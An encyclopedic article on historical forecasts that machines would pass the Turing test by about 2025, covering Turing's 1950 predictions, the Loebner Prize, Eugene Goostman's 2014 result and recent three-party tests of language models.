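# Forecasts that machines would pass for human by about 2025, and why the dates slip

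## What it means to pass for human, and how a dated forecast is scored

In the Turing test, a person questions hidden partners by text and must say which is human and which is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think, and he also guessed how well computers would do at it in about fifty years. Computer scientists, inventors, futurists and panels of experts have made many such guesses since. Some meant typed conversation, while others meant a voice on the telephone or a robot in the room. Many of their dates fall at or near 2025.

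Language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, passed short text tests at about the time many forecasters had named, but only when they were first told what sort of person to play. Where forecasts involved long conversations, expert questioners or physical presence, machines have either missed the dates or never been tested. Judging whether any of these forecasts was right requires a definition of passing and a forecast precise enough to compare with it.

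### The imitation game, with one witness or two

Turing began with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator must work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He called this the imitation game. In the version most researchers later adopted, the interrogator, or judge, has to tell a person from a machine. The hidden players are called witnesses, which was Turing's term. The human witness need only be honest, while the machine has to deceive the judge.

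This is a three-party test because a human and a machine answer at the same time. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human. Turing also knew this form, and in 1950 he compared it to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it parrot fashion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts that in a 1952 radio discussion he described a jury whose members each question a single hidden player. He saw a weakness in this version, since jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

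Two-party tests are easier to organise because they don't need a second human for every game. Jones and Bergen (2023) chose the format partly for that reason in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, and so did the makers of Human or Not, a public online game. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes the game as anonymous two-minute chats, each followed by a verdict of human or bot.

The three-party test is probably harder for the machine, for reasons Jones and Bergen (2026) give in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. An interrogator with one witness has to compare it with a mental picture of how people type, while an interrogator with two can put the same question to the machine and a real person. In a two-party test, a trusting interrogator can also call every witness human, and a suspicious one can call every witness a machine. The three-party test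 prevents this because exactly one witness is human and the interrogator must choose. Jones and Bergen note that interrogators in earlier three-party experiments with older language models spotted the machine more than 90% of the time, whereas some models had done far better in two-party tests. The models differed between those experiments, though, so the gap does not measure the effect of the format alone.

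### Three thresholds that people confuse

Turing forecast that by about the end of the twentieth century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. This means the machine would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time, and many later accounts treat 30% as the pass mark.

The percentage was part of Turing's prediction, not his criterion for passing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* stresses that the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted in the test, and that only the forecast fixed them. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reads Turing's paper the same way. Turing set no required duration or number of games. The closest he came to a standard was the comparison with the game played by a man and a woman, which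 gives a number only once someone plays that game and counts the errors.

In a three-party test, a machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. A stricter threshold than Turing's is 50%, the rate the machine would get if interrogators guessed at random. A machine that won 30% of games would satisfy Turing's forecast, but interrogators would still identify it correctly in the other 70%.

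The remaining threshold is parity, which a machine reaches when interrogators judge it human as often as they judge real humans human. In the two-party test that Jones and Bergen ran in 2023, interrogators judged only 66% of the human witnesses to be human. The best version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, reached 49.7%. That result cleared Turing's 30% and was about equal to chance, but fell well short of parity, so a journalist could have reported it as a pass or as a failure. In a three-party test, chance and parity are the same threshold, because the interrogator judges exactly one of the two witnesses human.

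A machine can also pass for human without being indistinguishable from one. If interrogators choose it over the real person in 70% of its three-party games, they have noticed some difference between the two witnesses but misjudged which one is human.

### Passing as a failure to find a difference

A machine passes a Turing test scored against chance when interrogators fail to find a difference between it and a human, whereas most experiments succeed by finding a difference. Statisticians call the assumption of no difference the null hypothesis, and failing to find a difference does not prove it. As Jones and Bergen conceded in 2023, a critic can always reply that the experimenters did not look hard enough or in the right way. Bored interrogators who click at random will also produce a 50% result, even if the machine types nothing.

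In a small test, judges can easily fail to do detectably better than chance. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to impersonate one of the team and had that person's friends and colleagues question both. The judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). Guessing would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in four, so the team reported no detectable difference from chance and sensibly claimed little from it.

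A machine can seem to pass simply because the experiment had too few games. In 20 games, interrogators must be right at least 15 times before a conventional two-sided test (at the 5% level) rules out guessing. If they can spot the machine 70% of the time, which is Turing's own figure, a 20-game experiment will still miss their ability in about 58% of attempts, and the machine will seem to have passed. A 200-game experiment would almost never miss it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discounts several celebrated competition results because a handful of fooled judges is weak evidence about the average interrogator.

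More games do not help if the interrogators are not trying, so experimenters also test a system that ought to fail, as a control. In their three-party study, Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. It won 11 of 60 games against undergraduates and 20 of 73 against paid online participants. That is still nearly a quarter of its games overall, but both results are clearly below half. The interrogators could therefore tell a human from a weak machine under the same conditions, which makes their failure with a stronger one informative. The control shows only that the experiment could detect a gap as wide as ELIZA's, and it might still miss a narrower one.

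In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separate two reasons an interrogator may be unable to tell texts apart. The texts may carry no trace of their source, or the interrogator may miss a trace that is there. They paired answers about short stories written by people and by language models, and more than 3,800 people judged the pairs. When asked to pick the human answer over one from GPT-5, people did only slightly better than guessing. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors identified the source with about 92% accuracy, and GPT-5 also did far better than people when it acted as the interrogator. The answers were fixed and written, with no chance to ask a follow-up question, so the figures do not carry over to live conversation. But they do count against Jones and Bergen's claim, made for the three-party format, that a machine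 at 50% is indistinguishable from a human. A 50% score shows only that those interrogators could not tell the two apart in the time they had.

### What makes the test easier or harder

A time limit restricts how many questions an interrogator can ask. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the typical conversation had 8 messages, counting both sides. In a 15-minute version, it had 22. With an hour or two, an interrogator would have time to return to an earlier answer and check it, or to teach the witness something and later test whether the witness remembers it.

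The result also depends on who the interrogators are. Turing wrote of an "average interrogator", and *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) takes "average" to describe the whole group of interrogators rather than each member of it. An adversarial test uses people who know how machines fail and try to expose them, which most members of the public don't do. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the three-party games, while the few who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were right more often. The evidence on experience is mixed. In 2023 Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at identifying them, but in their later study neither advantage held in both groups of participants. Undergraduates did somewhat better than online workers, possibly, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More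 Human Than Real Humans*, because student interrogators could ask student witnesses about the campus they shared.

A machine's result depends heavily on the persona prompt, the instructions that tell a language model what kind of person to pretend to be. The prompt in the three-party study called for an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to almost 50% depending on its prompt, so the result partly reflects the skill of whoever wrote the instructions. The language of the test also matters. Switching out of English was among the interrogators' more successful tactics in 2023, so a pass in English is weak evidence about a test in Finnish or Yoruba.

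The largest differences come from the channel, meaning the senses through which the interrogator meets the witness. Turing deliberately shut out sight, touch and the sound of a voice, because he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Later forecasters often let them back in, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad extended the test to bodily behaviour under the name Total Turing Test. Five channels cover the forecasts, each with its everyday counterpart:

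- **Text:** a chat window on a shop's website, where the customer wonders who is typing.
- **Voice:** a telephone call to a restaurant to book a table.
- **Video:** a job interview on a laptop screen.
- **Body at a glance:** a receptionist whom a visitor passes on the way to the lift.
- **Body in prolonged contact:** a carer who helps an elderly man wash, dress and eat every morning.

Passing for human in one respect, such as appearance, does not mean a machine will pass in another, such as conversation. A machine receptionist needs a convincing face and posture for a few seconds and may never have to speak, while a machine carer needs convincing skin, warmth, breath, grip and conversation, all at once and for months.

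### Scoring a date

The forecast horizon is the number of years between the day someone makes a forecast and the predicted date, which was about fifty years for Turing. Slippage is the number of years by which the forecaster later postpones that date, or by which the event misses it. Someone who predicts 2025 in 2015, then 2032 when asked again in 2020, has slipped by seven years, and the horizon has grown from ten years to twelve. A forecaster who says every January that the machine is ten years away keeps a constant horizon but slips by a year each year, so the latest forecast never reaches the date when it could be proved wrong.

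Resolution criteria are the written conditions for deciding whether the forecast event has happened. For a Turing test, they would have to specify the format, channel, length, interrogators, threshold, number of games and deadline. Small details can change the result. For example, a criterion of "not significantly different from chance" is easier to meet with fewer games.

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording of a forecast matters. In October 2025, a university team runs 400 five-minute, three-party text games with ordinary volunteers. The machine wins 200 of them, and a control chatbot does badly in separate games. A journal publishes the result in March 2026. Three forecasters had each made a prediction in January 2015, with a horizon of about ten years.

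| Wording of the forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "By the end of 2025 a machine will win at least 45% of 200 or more five-minute, three-party text games." | On time | The games took place in October 2025 and the machine won half. |
| "By the end of 2025 a journal will have published a result of that kind." | Late | Publication came in March 2026, a slippage of under three months. |
| "By 2025 machines will pass for human." | Unscorable | The sentence fixes no channel, length, interrogators or threshold, and "by 2025" could mean the start of the year or its end. |

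The machine and the games are the same in every row. Under the last wording, an admirer of the forecaster can cite the text games and a critic can cite the absence of any robot carer, and the wording doesn't settle the dispute. The fairest way to score such a forecast is to list the readings it allows and give a verdict on each.

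## Turing's 1950 forecast for the year 2000

Turing's forecast is far easier to score than "by 2025 machines will pass for human". He predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. He also specified that the computer would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹. Copeland (2004) notes in *The Essential Turing*, an annotated collection of Turing's papers, that some commentators have reversed the percentage and credited Turing with predicting that machines would fool 70% of interrogators.

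Turing presented the forecast as a belief. He admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. His friend Robin Gandy, who thought the paper was meant partly as propaganda, remembered Turing reading passages of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. But Turing published his calculations, so readers can see which of them went wrong.

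### How much memory the game would need

Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in, which is the number of binary digits, or bits, it can hold. By this measure, a wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits, and the computer then running at Manchester had about 165,000.

Turing began with estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, and he inclined to the lower values. He believed that most of this capacity held visual impressions and that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction. He would therefore be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man", presumably because a blind witness would have no visual memories for the machine to match. That figure is a tenth of the lowest estimate, and Turing gave no reason for choosing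 that particular fraction.

| Store | Bits | Multiple of Turing's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester computer, 1950 | 165,000 | about 1/6,000 |
| Store that Turing thought practicable in 1950 | 10⁷ | 1/100 |
| Turing's estimate for the imitation game | 10⁹ | 1 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition, by his figure | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 |
| Human brain, lowest estimate he cited | 10¹⁰ | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, at 16 bits per parameter | 6.5 × 10¹² | about 6,500 |
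| Human brain, highest estimate he cited | 10¹⁵ | 1,000,000 |

Turing expected engineers to supply the memory in time, and they did. His figure of 10⁹ bits is 125 megabytes. He counted the Manchester machine's magnetic tracks as part of its store, so a hard disc counts too, and discs of that size became common in home computers in the early 1990s. Working memory reached about the same size in ordinary computers by around 2000. *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), the text of a 1995 talk by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, mentions a 16-gigabyte database of stock-market trades from 1993, which is 128 times Turing's figure. Kurzweil also estimated that a given sum bought about 100 million times as much computer memory in 1995 as in 1948.

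Llama-3.1-405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, did about as well as the human players in Jones and Bergen's five-minute, three-party games, but it uses far more storage than the 125 megabytes Turing estimated. It has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, some 6,500 times Turing's estimate. Engineers can store the parameters less precisely, with some loss of quality, which lowers the multiple to about 3,200 at 8 bits and 1,600 at 4.

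Llama shows that a store of that size can be enough, but a smaller one might also do, since the model holds computer code and several languages that a short chat in English doesn't need. The factor of 6,500 is therefore an upper limit on Turing's error, and memory was growing fast enough to make up such a factor in decades. Llama's size is also within the range he quoted for the whole brain, near the middle on a logarithmic scale. His estimate was too low because he started at the bottom of that range and then divided by ten.

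He was less accurate about speed. Turing thought computers probably didn't need to be any faster, because their components already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which left a "margin of safety". But a brain runs billions of cells at once, while the Manchester machine performed one operation at a time. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word or fragment of a word it produces, or about 800 billion operations for Llama. At 10,000 operations a second, a generous speed for 1950, producing a single fragment would take about two and a half years.

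### Sixty programmers, or one child

Turing believed that the main difficulty would be writing the program. He produced about 1,000 binary digits of program a day himself, so he worked out what a team could do in the time available:

60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

That is just enough to fill the store, provided that the team works every day of the year and, as Turing put it, "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". With 250 working days a year, the total drops to 7.5 × 10⁸ bits, which leaves a quarter of the store empty. Turing's calculation also assumes that a person has to write every bit in the store.

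It is tempting to read this as the source of the date, but the sum can't supply one. Turing was free to choose the number of workers, and 600 of them would have finished in five years. He had already given the fifty years earlier in the paper, without any argument for it. What the sum does show is that the job was of a size people could at least contemplate. Even so, he thought that "some more expeditious method" was desirable. (Sixty people writing out Llama's parameters at his pace would need about 300,000 years.)

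Turing's quicker method was to write a program that imitated a child's mind and then educate it. He divided an adult mind into its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped the state at birth would be easy to program because it was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

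Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learnt, change its design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. It ought to be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a remedy instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

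Turing considered teaching the machine with rewards and punishments. It would be built to become more likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before a reward, and less likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before a punishment. He saw this as seriously limited, because a teacher who can communicate only in this way can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. He gave the example of a child who has to learn a poem by guessing, is hit for every wrong guess, and ends up very sore. He therefore wanted a second channel, in which the teacher gave the machine facts and orders in a symbolic language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered the method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

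Language models come from a similar division of labour. Engineers write a fairly short program, whose parameters hold no knowledge at first, and then train it on text. The program predicts the next word or fragment, compares its prediction with what comes next, and adjusts its parameters to make the right answer more probable. Every fragment of text provides a correction, which gets round the shortage of information that worried Turing, though not in a way he proposed. Developers usually add a later stage in which people's example answers and ratings steer the model, which is closer to the teaching Turing described. He also expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which is still a fair description of the people who train these models.

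Turing badly underestimated how much training machines would need, at least in the case of language models. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion words and word fragments. A person taking in 50,000 words a day would need more than half a million years to get through them.

### The experiment at the end of the century

In January 2000, Dartmouth College in New Hampshire hosted that year's Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversation programs, alongside a conference on the future of the Turing test. According to *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), a report in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, the judges correctly identified the witnesses as human or machine 91% of the time after five minutes and 93% after fifteen. Turing had predicted 70% at most. According to Copeland, the judges mistook a human for a computer ten times and never mistook a computer for a human.

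The winning program was ALICE, which compared the judge's words with a large set of stored patterns and returned the reply attached to whichever one matched. When a judge at a later contest said good morning and asked why it had entered, ALICE returned the greeting and then recited some facts about the prize and its sponsor. A computer in 2000 could easily hold the 10⁹ bits that Turing had asked for, but nobody knew what to store in them.

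James Moor, the Dartmouth philosopher who organised the contest, told The Dartmouth that the programs had not improved dramatically. In *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001), he treated the result as disconfirming Turing's prediction and saw no serious competitor in prospect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is little doubt that Turing would have been disappointed.

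The contest did not quite match Turing's forecast, because the Dartmouth judges questioned one witness at a time and his prediction was about a three-player game. Copeland thinks this put the machines at a disadvantage, because suspicious judges called people computers. He finds the same habit in tests of Parry, a 1970s program that imitated a patient with paranoia. The Parry judges made five mistakes in ten interviews, and four of those mistakes were taking a human for the program. Such suspicion could cancel the advantage that Jones and Bergen expect machines to have in two-party tests.

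The forecast fails in either format. The final of the 2008 Loebner contest used the three-party format with five-minute games, and no machine reached 30% there either, eight years after Turing's date (Shah and Warwick, 2010, *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game*).

### "At least 100 years"

Turing returned to the subject twice on BBC radio, and his second statement seems to contradict his first. In the first, a May 1951 talk that Copeland prints, he thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was replying. He kept the date of 2000, and his standard sounds, if anything, stricter than fooling 30% of interrogators.

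Eight months later, Newman, Turing and colleagues (1952) debated the question on the BBC's Third Programme, in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the Manchester computer project, suggested that the match between man and machine was a long way off if the machine was "to stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing agreed: "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

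If Turing was answering the same question as in 1950, his forecast had slipped from 2000 to 2052 or later within about fifteen months. Shah and Warwick call the remark his "modified prediction", but Copeland thinks it concerns "success of a more substantial nature". Copeland restates it as a claim that before 2052 no computer will deceive jurors as often as a man imitating a woman does, with no questions barred in either game.

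Some details support the view that the broadcast posed a harder question than the 1950 paper. Turing did not mention the five-minute limit on the radio, and Newman, an expert on machines, offered to write the questions just after Turing had said that the jury "should not be expert about machines". On the other hand, the interrogator of 1950 could also ask about almost anything, and "any chance", read literally, is an easy standard to meet. Copeland added the comparison with the game between the man and the woman, which Turing did not mention in the broadcast.

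Other remarks in the same discussion suggest that Turing had become less optimistic. Newman thought it most unlikely that engineers would ever make computers more than "a thousand or two times" faster, though they had done far better than that well before 2000. Turing replied that "all the real technical difficulty" lay in this time factor, but he took some comfort from brains managing in a reasonable time. In 1950 he had thought that computers were probably fast enough already. He also told Newman and colleagues that his own experimental machine had learnt very slowly and needed a great deal of teaching.

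Turing may also have been careful in public. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied the BBC scripts, recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that a producer who met Turing in 1950 found him reluctant to talk about the paper and suspected that a bad reception had made him "excessively cautious". But Turing's talk of May 1951, given after that meeting, still gave the end of the century as his date. The later answer was probably not a slip of the tongue either, since the speakers read from prepared scripts and Turing revised his more than anyone. Goncalves (2020), a doctoral thesis, argues that Turing's versions of the test grew out of a running dispute with particular critics, including the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who took part in the broadcast. That makes it risky to treat his remarks as successive answers to the same question.

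Turing was probably answering a harder question in the second broadcast, and probably with less confidence than before. The main reason to think the question was harder is that only eight months separate the two broadcasts. In IEEE Spectrum, Proudfoot goes further and calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around the start of this century. She is right about the 1950 paper, where he predicted only that machines would fool interrogators three times in ten, but her view is much harder to reconcile with his talk of May 1951.

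"At least 100 years" is also an odd forecast to score, because it sets an earliest date but no deadline. Only a machine that succeeds before 2052 can refute it. Read literally, it has already proved too pessimistic, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators could type whatever they liked and the best language models had much more than "any chance". Under Copeland's reading, the result would depend on a comparison with human impostors, which those games did not include.

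### Whether people would say that machines think

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed enough for people to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss.

This forecast is about language, so it could come true even if no machine ever fooled anybody. A poll would be a good way to settle it, although Turing's paper begins by calling it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think. Without a poll, the evidence is anecdotal and mostly goes against him. When The Dartmouth described his ideas in 2000, its reporter put quotation marks around "think", and philosophers at the conference nearby were still disputing whether machines could.

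Kurzweil judged the prediction more favorably in his 1995 talk. He pointed to programs that traded shares and read electrocardiograms, and credited Turing with foreseeing that machine intelligence would become so common that people would fail to notice it. But Turing predicted nearly the opposite. He expected people to speak of machines as thinking, which they would not do if they failed to notice the machines' intelligence.

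Turing saw why people might refuse to call a machine intelligent. In a 1948 report, which both Kurzweil and Copeland quote, he observed that anyone who can explain or predict a thing's behaviour is little tempted to call it intelligent. In the 1952 discussion he said one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". A program like ALICE, which looks up its replies in a list, stops seeming mysterious as soon as someone sees the list. A machine that has learnt from examples is more likely to remain mysterious if even its teachers cannot say quite how it works.

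## The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman, 1991–2019

ALICE, the winner at Dartmouth in 2000, used a method more than thirty years old. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced it in 1966 with ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each message for keywords and returned a reply stored under the one it found. If the user mentioned a father, for instance, it could reply with a request to hear more about the family. It could also turn the user's words into a question by swapping the pronouns, so that "I am angry with my boss" became "Why are you angry with your boss?" If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

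In 1969 the psychologist Robert Epstein typed complaints about his father into ELIZA and was enchanted by the answers. Epstein (2006), in *My Date with a Robot*, attributes the program's success to the easy role Weizenbaum gave it, that of a Rogerian therapist. Such therapists mostly reflect back what the patient says, so ELIZA could respond without knowing anything about fathers.

### A contest whose rules kept changing

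Hugh Loebner, an American inventor, set up his prize in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, which Epstein had founded. Epstein and Weizenbaum both sat on the committee that planned the first contest, held in 1991. Judges typed to hidden programs and humans, and the program they found most humanlike won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, even if it had fooled no one.

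Loebner also offered two larger awards, which nobody ever won. A silver medal and $25,000 would go to the first program that judges could not tell from a human in typed conversation. The gold medal and $100,000 required a program to handle sound and images as well, and the contest was to end once somebody won the gold.

Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick complain in *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests* (2010) that the format changed often. Both were then at the University of Reading, and they helped to run several of the contests.

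| Years | What each judge did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1994 | Questioned one witness at a time, on a single topic the witness had named | Varied |
| 1995–2003 | Questioned one witness at a time, on any subject | Varied; 5 minutes in 2003 |
| 2004–2007 | Questioned a program and a human side by side | Over 20 minutes a pair |
| 2008 | Questioned a program and a human side by side | 5 minutes a pair |
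| 2009 | Questioned a program and a human one after the other | 10 minutes a pair |
| From 2010 | Questioned a program and a human side by side | 25 minutes a pair |
| 2019 | Chatted, as a member of the public, with programs known to be programs | Four-day exhibition |

These changes make it hard to tell whether the programs were improving. The highest mark any judge gave a program fell from 48 in 2004 to 28 in 2006, which *Emotion in the Turing Test* (Shah and Warwick, 2009) called a downward trend. *2008 Loebner Prize* (Shah, 2009) blamed the switch from single witnesses to pairs, but the judges questioned pairs in both years. A more likely cause is a rule Loebner introduced in 2006 that made each reply appear letter by letter, so a program had to imitate typing as well as conversation. There were only four judges a year, so the fall could also be due to chance.

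Judges also sometimes mistook people for machines. In 1991, some thought a woman was a machine because she produced long, informative paragraphs at dictation speed without a typing error.

Loebner died in 2016, and the contest kept its traditional form for two more years. In 2019 the organisers removed the hidden humans and let visitors to an exhibition in Swansea talk to 17 chatbots. Mitsuku, by the British programmer Steve Worswick, won for a record fifth time, and by 2020 the prize was defunct.

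### Why longer lists did not lead to conversation

Most entrants built on ELIZA. Albert One, the winner in 1998 and 1999, combined several smaller programs, including a version of ELIZA. Rollo Carpenter took a different approach with Jabberwacky, which won in 2005 and 2006, and with its successor, Cleverbot. Cleverbot stores what people type to it. It answers a new message by finding a similar one in its old conversations and returning what a person once said in reply. Each answer therefore sounds human, but successive answers may come from different people with different names, jobs and opinions.

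Shah and Warwick saw considerable improvement by 2008, when programs could recall information and talk about their own interests, although their recall was very limited. Scott Jensen, a judge in that year's preliminary round, told eleven of the programs that his car was red and asked what colour it was. Three answered correctly, but only Eugene Goostman still had the answer when he asked again later. Another program prompted judges to ask whether an orange or the moon was larger, but failed when a judge asked about a house and a mouse.

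Adding replies could fix any one of these failures, but the number of replies needed grows much faster than a programmer can write them. If a program has good answers to 10,000 remarks, but the right answer also depends on the previous remark, there are up to 100 million combinations to cover. With one more remark, there are up to a trillion. People avoid this problem by keeping track of the conversation and working out a reply from it, an ability that a longer list of replies doesn't give a program.

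Keeping the judge from asking a hard question took much less work than answering one. A program could make a joke, take offence, change the subject or ask a question of its own. In transcripts of tests held in 2012 and 2014, Eugene Goostman repeatedly gets out of difficulty with the same stored sentence, "And I forgot to ask you where you are from". (The machine is unnamed in the 2012 transcripts, but this sentence and the machine's claim to be 13 identify it.) Elbot, the 2008 winner, openly joked about being a robot, which some judges took for a human's sense of humour.

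Such tricks could win the bronze medal because a program only had to beat its rivals in a short conversation. Jason Hutchens, who won in 1996, advised future entrants never to try anything innovative, since nobody who did had ever won. The prize money was too small to pay for a research team, and Shah points out that the hobbyists who built most of the programs had no research funding.

People who don't suspect a machine are even easier to fool than Loebner's judges, who knew that some of their witnesses were machines. Slate (2014) describes MGonz, a program by Mark Humphrys that kept a student arguing for 90 minutes in 1989, mainly by insulting him. This worked because an insult fits almost any point in a quarrel.

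### Reading, 2008: one judge short

Shah and Warwick brought the contest to Reading in October 2008 and redesigned it around Turing's five minutes of questioning. Shah explains that they did not think the machines were ready for Loebner's twenty minutes or more. Thirteen programs entered. In the preliminary round, over a hundred judges aged 8 to 64 questioned them one at a time. The organisers invited the best six to the final, and five took part.

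In the final, judges questioned a program and a human side by side on a split screen and could talk about anything. Each program played 12 such games, three times as many as in each of the previous four years. There were 96 tests in all, including control pairs of two humans or two machines (Shah, 2016, *The Turing test is more than mere theatre*).

Elbot did best, fooling 3 of its 12 judges (25%). Eugene Goostman and a program called Ultra Hal fooled one each. A journalist from The Times took both Elbot and Eugene for human and mistook a woman whose first language was not English for a machine. According to the organisers, a group of philosophers who served as judges, led by Luciano Floridi, who later published a critique of the contest, were right in fewer than 56% of their verdicts without realising it.

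Elbot's 25% was one judge short of Turing's 30%, since fooling 4 out of 12 would have been 33%. A machine that fools 30% of judges on average would fool three or fewer out of twelve about half the time. The result therefore can't show that Elbot fell short of Turing's forecast, although it shows that no machine had demonstrably met it.

*AISB Symposium on the Turing Test* (Andrew, 2009), a report from a conference held alongside the final, states that Elbot's author would have won gold if the program had fooled 30% of the judges. This is wrong, because the gold medal also required sound and images.

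Four years later the same organisers tested whether paired games really are harder for machines by running both formats at Bletchley Park on the same day, with the same five programs (Shah, Warwick and colleagues, 2014, *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*). Judges misidentified the machine in 8 of 60 paired games (13%) and in 7 of 30 one-to-one games (23%). This fits the usual expectation, but a gap this size could easily arise by chance in so few games. Judges in the paired games also had to divide their five minutes between two witnesses.

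### The Royal Society, 2014

Eugene Goostman is a program that imitates a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen began work on it in Saint Petersburg in 2001. Warwick and Shah tested it and four other programs at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, sixty years after Turing's death. Thirty judges each played one five-minute paired game against each program, for a total of 150 games.

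Ten of the thirty judges (33%) did not correctly identify Eugene as a machine. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, concluded that Eugene was the first machine to pass the Turing test in unrestricted conversation. They defined passing as being misidentified more than 30% of the time after five minutes. If one more judge had been correct, the rate would have been exactly 30% and Eugene would not have passed.

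In one transcript, a judge asked Eugene what it had eaten for breakfast. Eugene complained about "the third degree" and asked what she did for a living. She eventually judged it to be a human with imperfect English, and the woman she was questioning alongside it to be a machine. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, found the woman's replies a bit dull, while Eugene kept the conversation moving.

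Warwick announced the result at the end of the second day. A reporter for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, noticed that there was no big party. Other computer scientists soon disputed the claim.

Many critics objected to Eugene's persona. Slate's writer argued that judges expect a less coherent conversation from a speaker who is both young and foreign. They can attribute ignorance to his age and garbled answers to poor English. Shah had replied to a similar complaint in 2008 that Turing never required the players to be native speakers. She is right, and Turing's game depends on pretence anyway. But the organisers told the judges that the hidden humans might include children and non-native speakers, which made Eugene's story more believable. A fairer test would have compared Eugene with real Ukrainian 13-year-olds writing in English, so that judges could see what such children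 can do.

Some critics also claimed that the judges knew about the Ukrainian boy in advance. Strathearn and Ma repeat this in *The Multimodal Turing Test for Realistic Humanoid Robots with Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, along with the charge that Eugene's creators handpicked the judges. Warwick and Shah write that they gave judges no information about particular witnesses, and that the judges answered a call for participants. The thirty judges included a Fellow of the Royal Society, a professor of artificial intelligence, a member of the House of Lords and two actors. An actor from the television comedy Red Dwarf recalls a personal invitation from Warwick in a newspaper column, *Turing test*, so recruitment was not entirely open. This does not show that the organisers favoured Eugene, but the judges were not a random sample of the public. The organisers' own account, *Eugene Goostman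 has done it again!*, names an independent adjudicator, John Barnden of the University of Birmingham.

Five minutes split between two witnesses also left little time for questions. The judge who asked about breakfast sent Eugene only six messages. Warwick and Shah accept that a longer test would be stronger, but reply that five minutes was Turing's figure. That is a good defence of the event as a test of his forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast a criterion for passing. The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber made this point within days in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014). He argues that Turing was predicting success at something much easier than his test, and that ELIZA had arguably managed it in the 1960s with the same tricks Eugene used. ELIZA's results with Jones and Bergen's interrogators give him some support, though they fell short of 30%.

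Judges could mark each witness as human, machine or unsure, and Warwick and Shah count "unsure" as a failure to identify the witness correctly. Judges could also call both witnesses human, although they knew that one was a machine. Half of the eight mistakes in paired games in the 2012 tests were of this kind. Eugene's 33% is therefore not a win rate and is not directly comparable with the results of later three-party tests. The two papers on the event also give different accounts of its procedure. According to the first, judges could reread both conversations before deciding, but according to the second, the screen went blank and they had to rely on memory.

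The organisers can reasonably claim that Eugene did about as well as Turing had predicted for 2000, though some fourteen years late and by a margin of one verdict. They had much less reason to say it had passed the Turing test, and in their 2016 paper they describe the event more modestly as a step on the way.

### What the insiders expected

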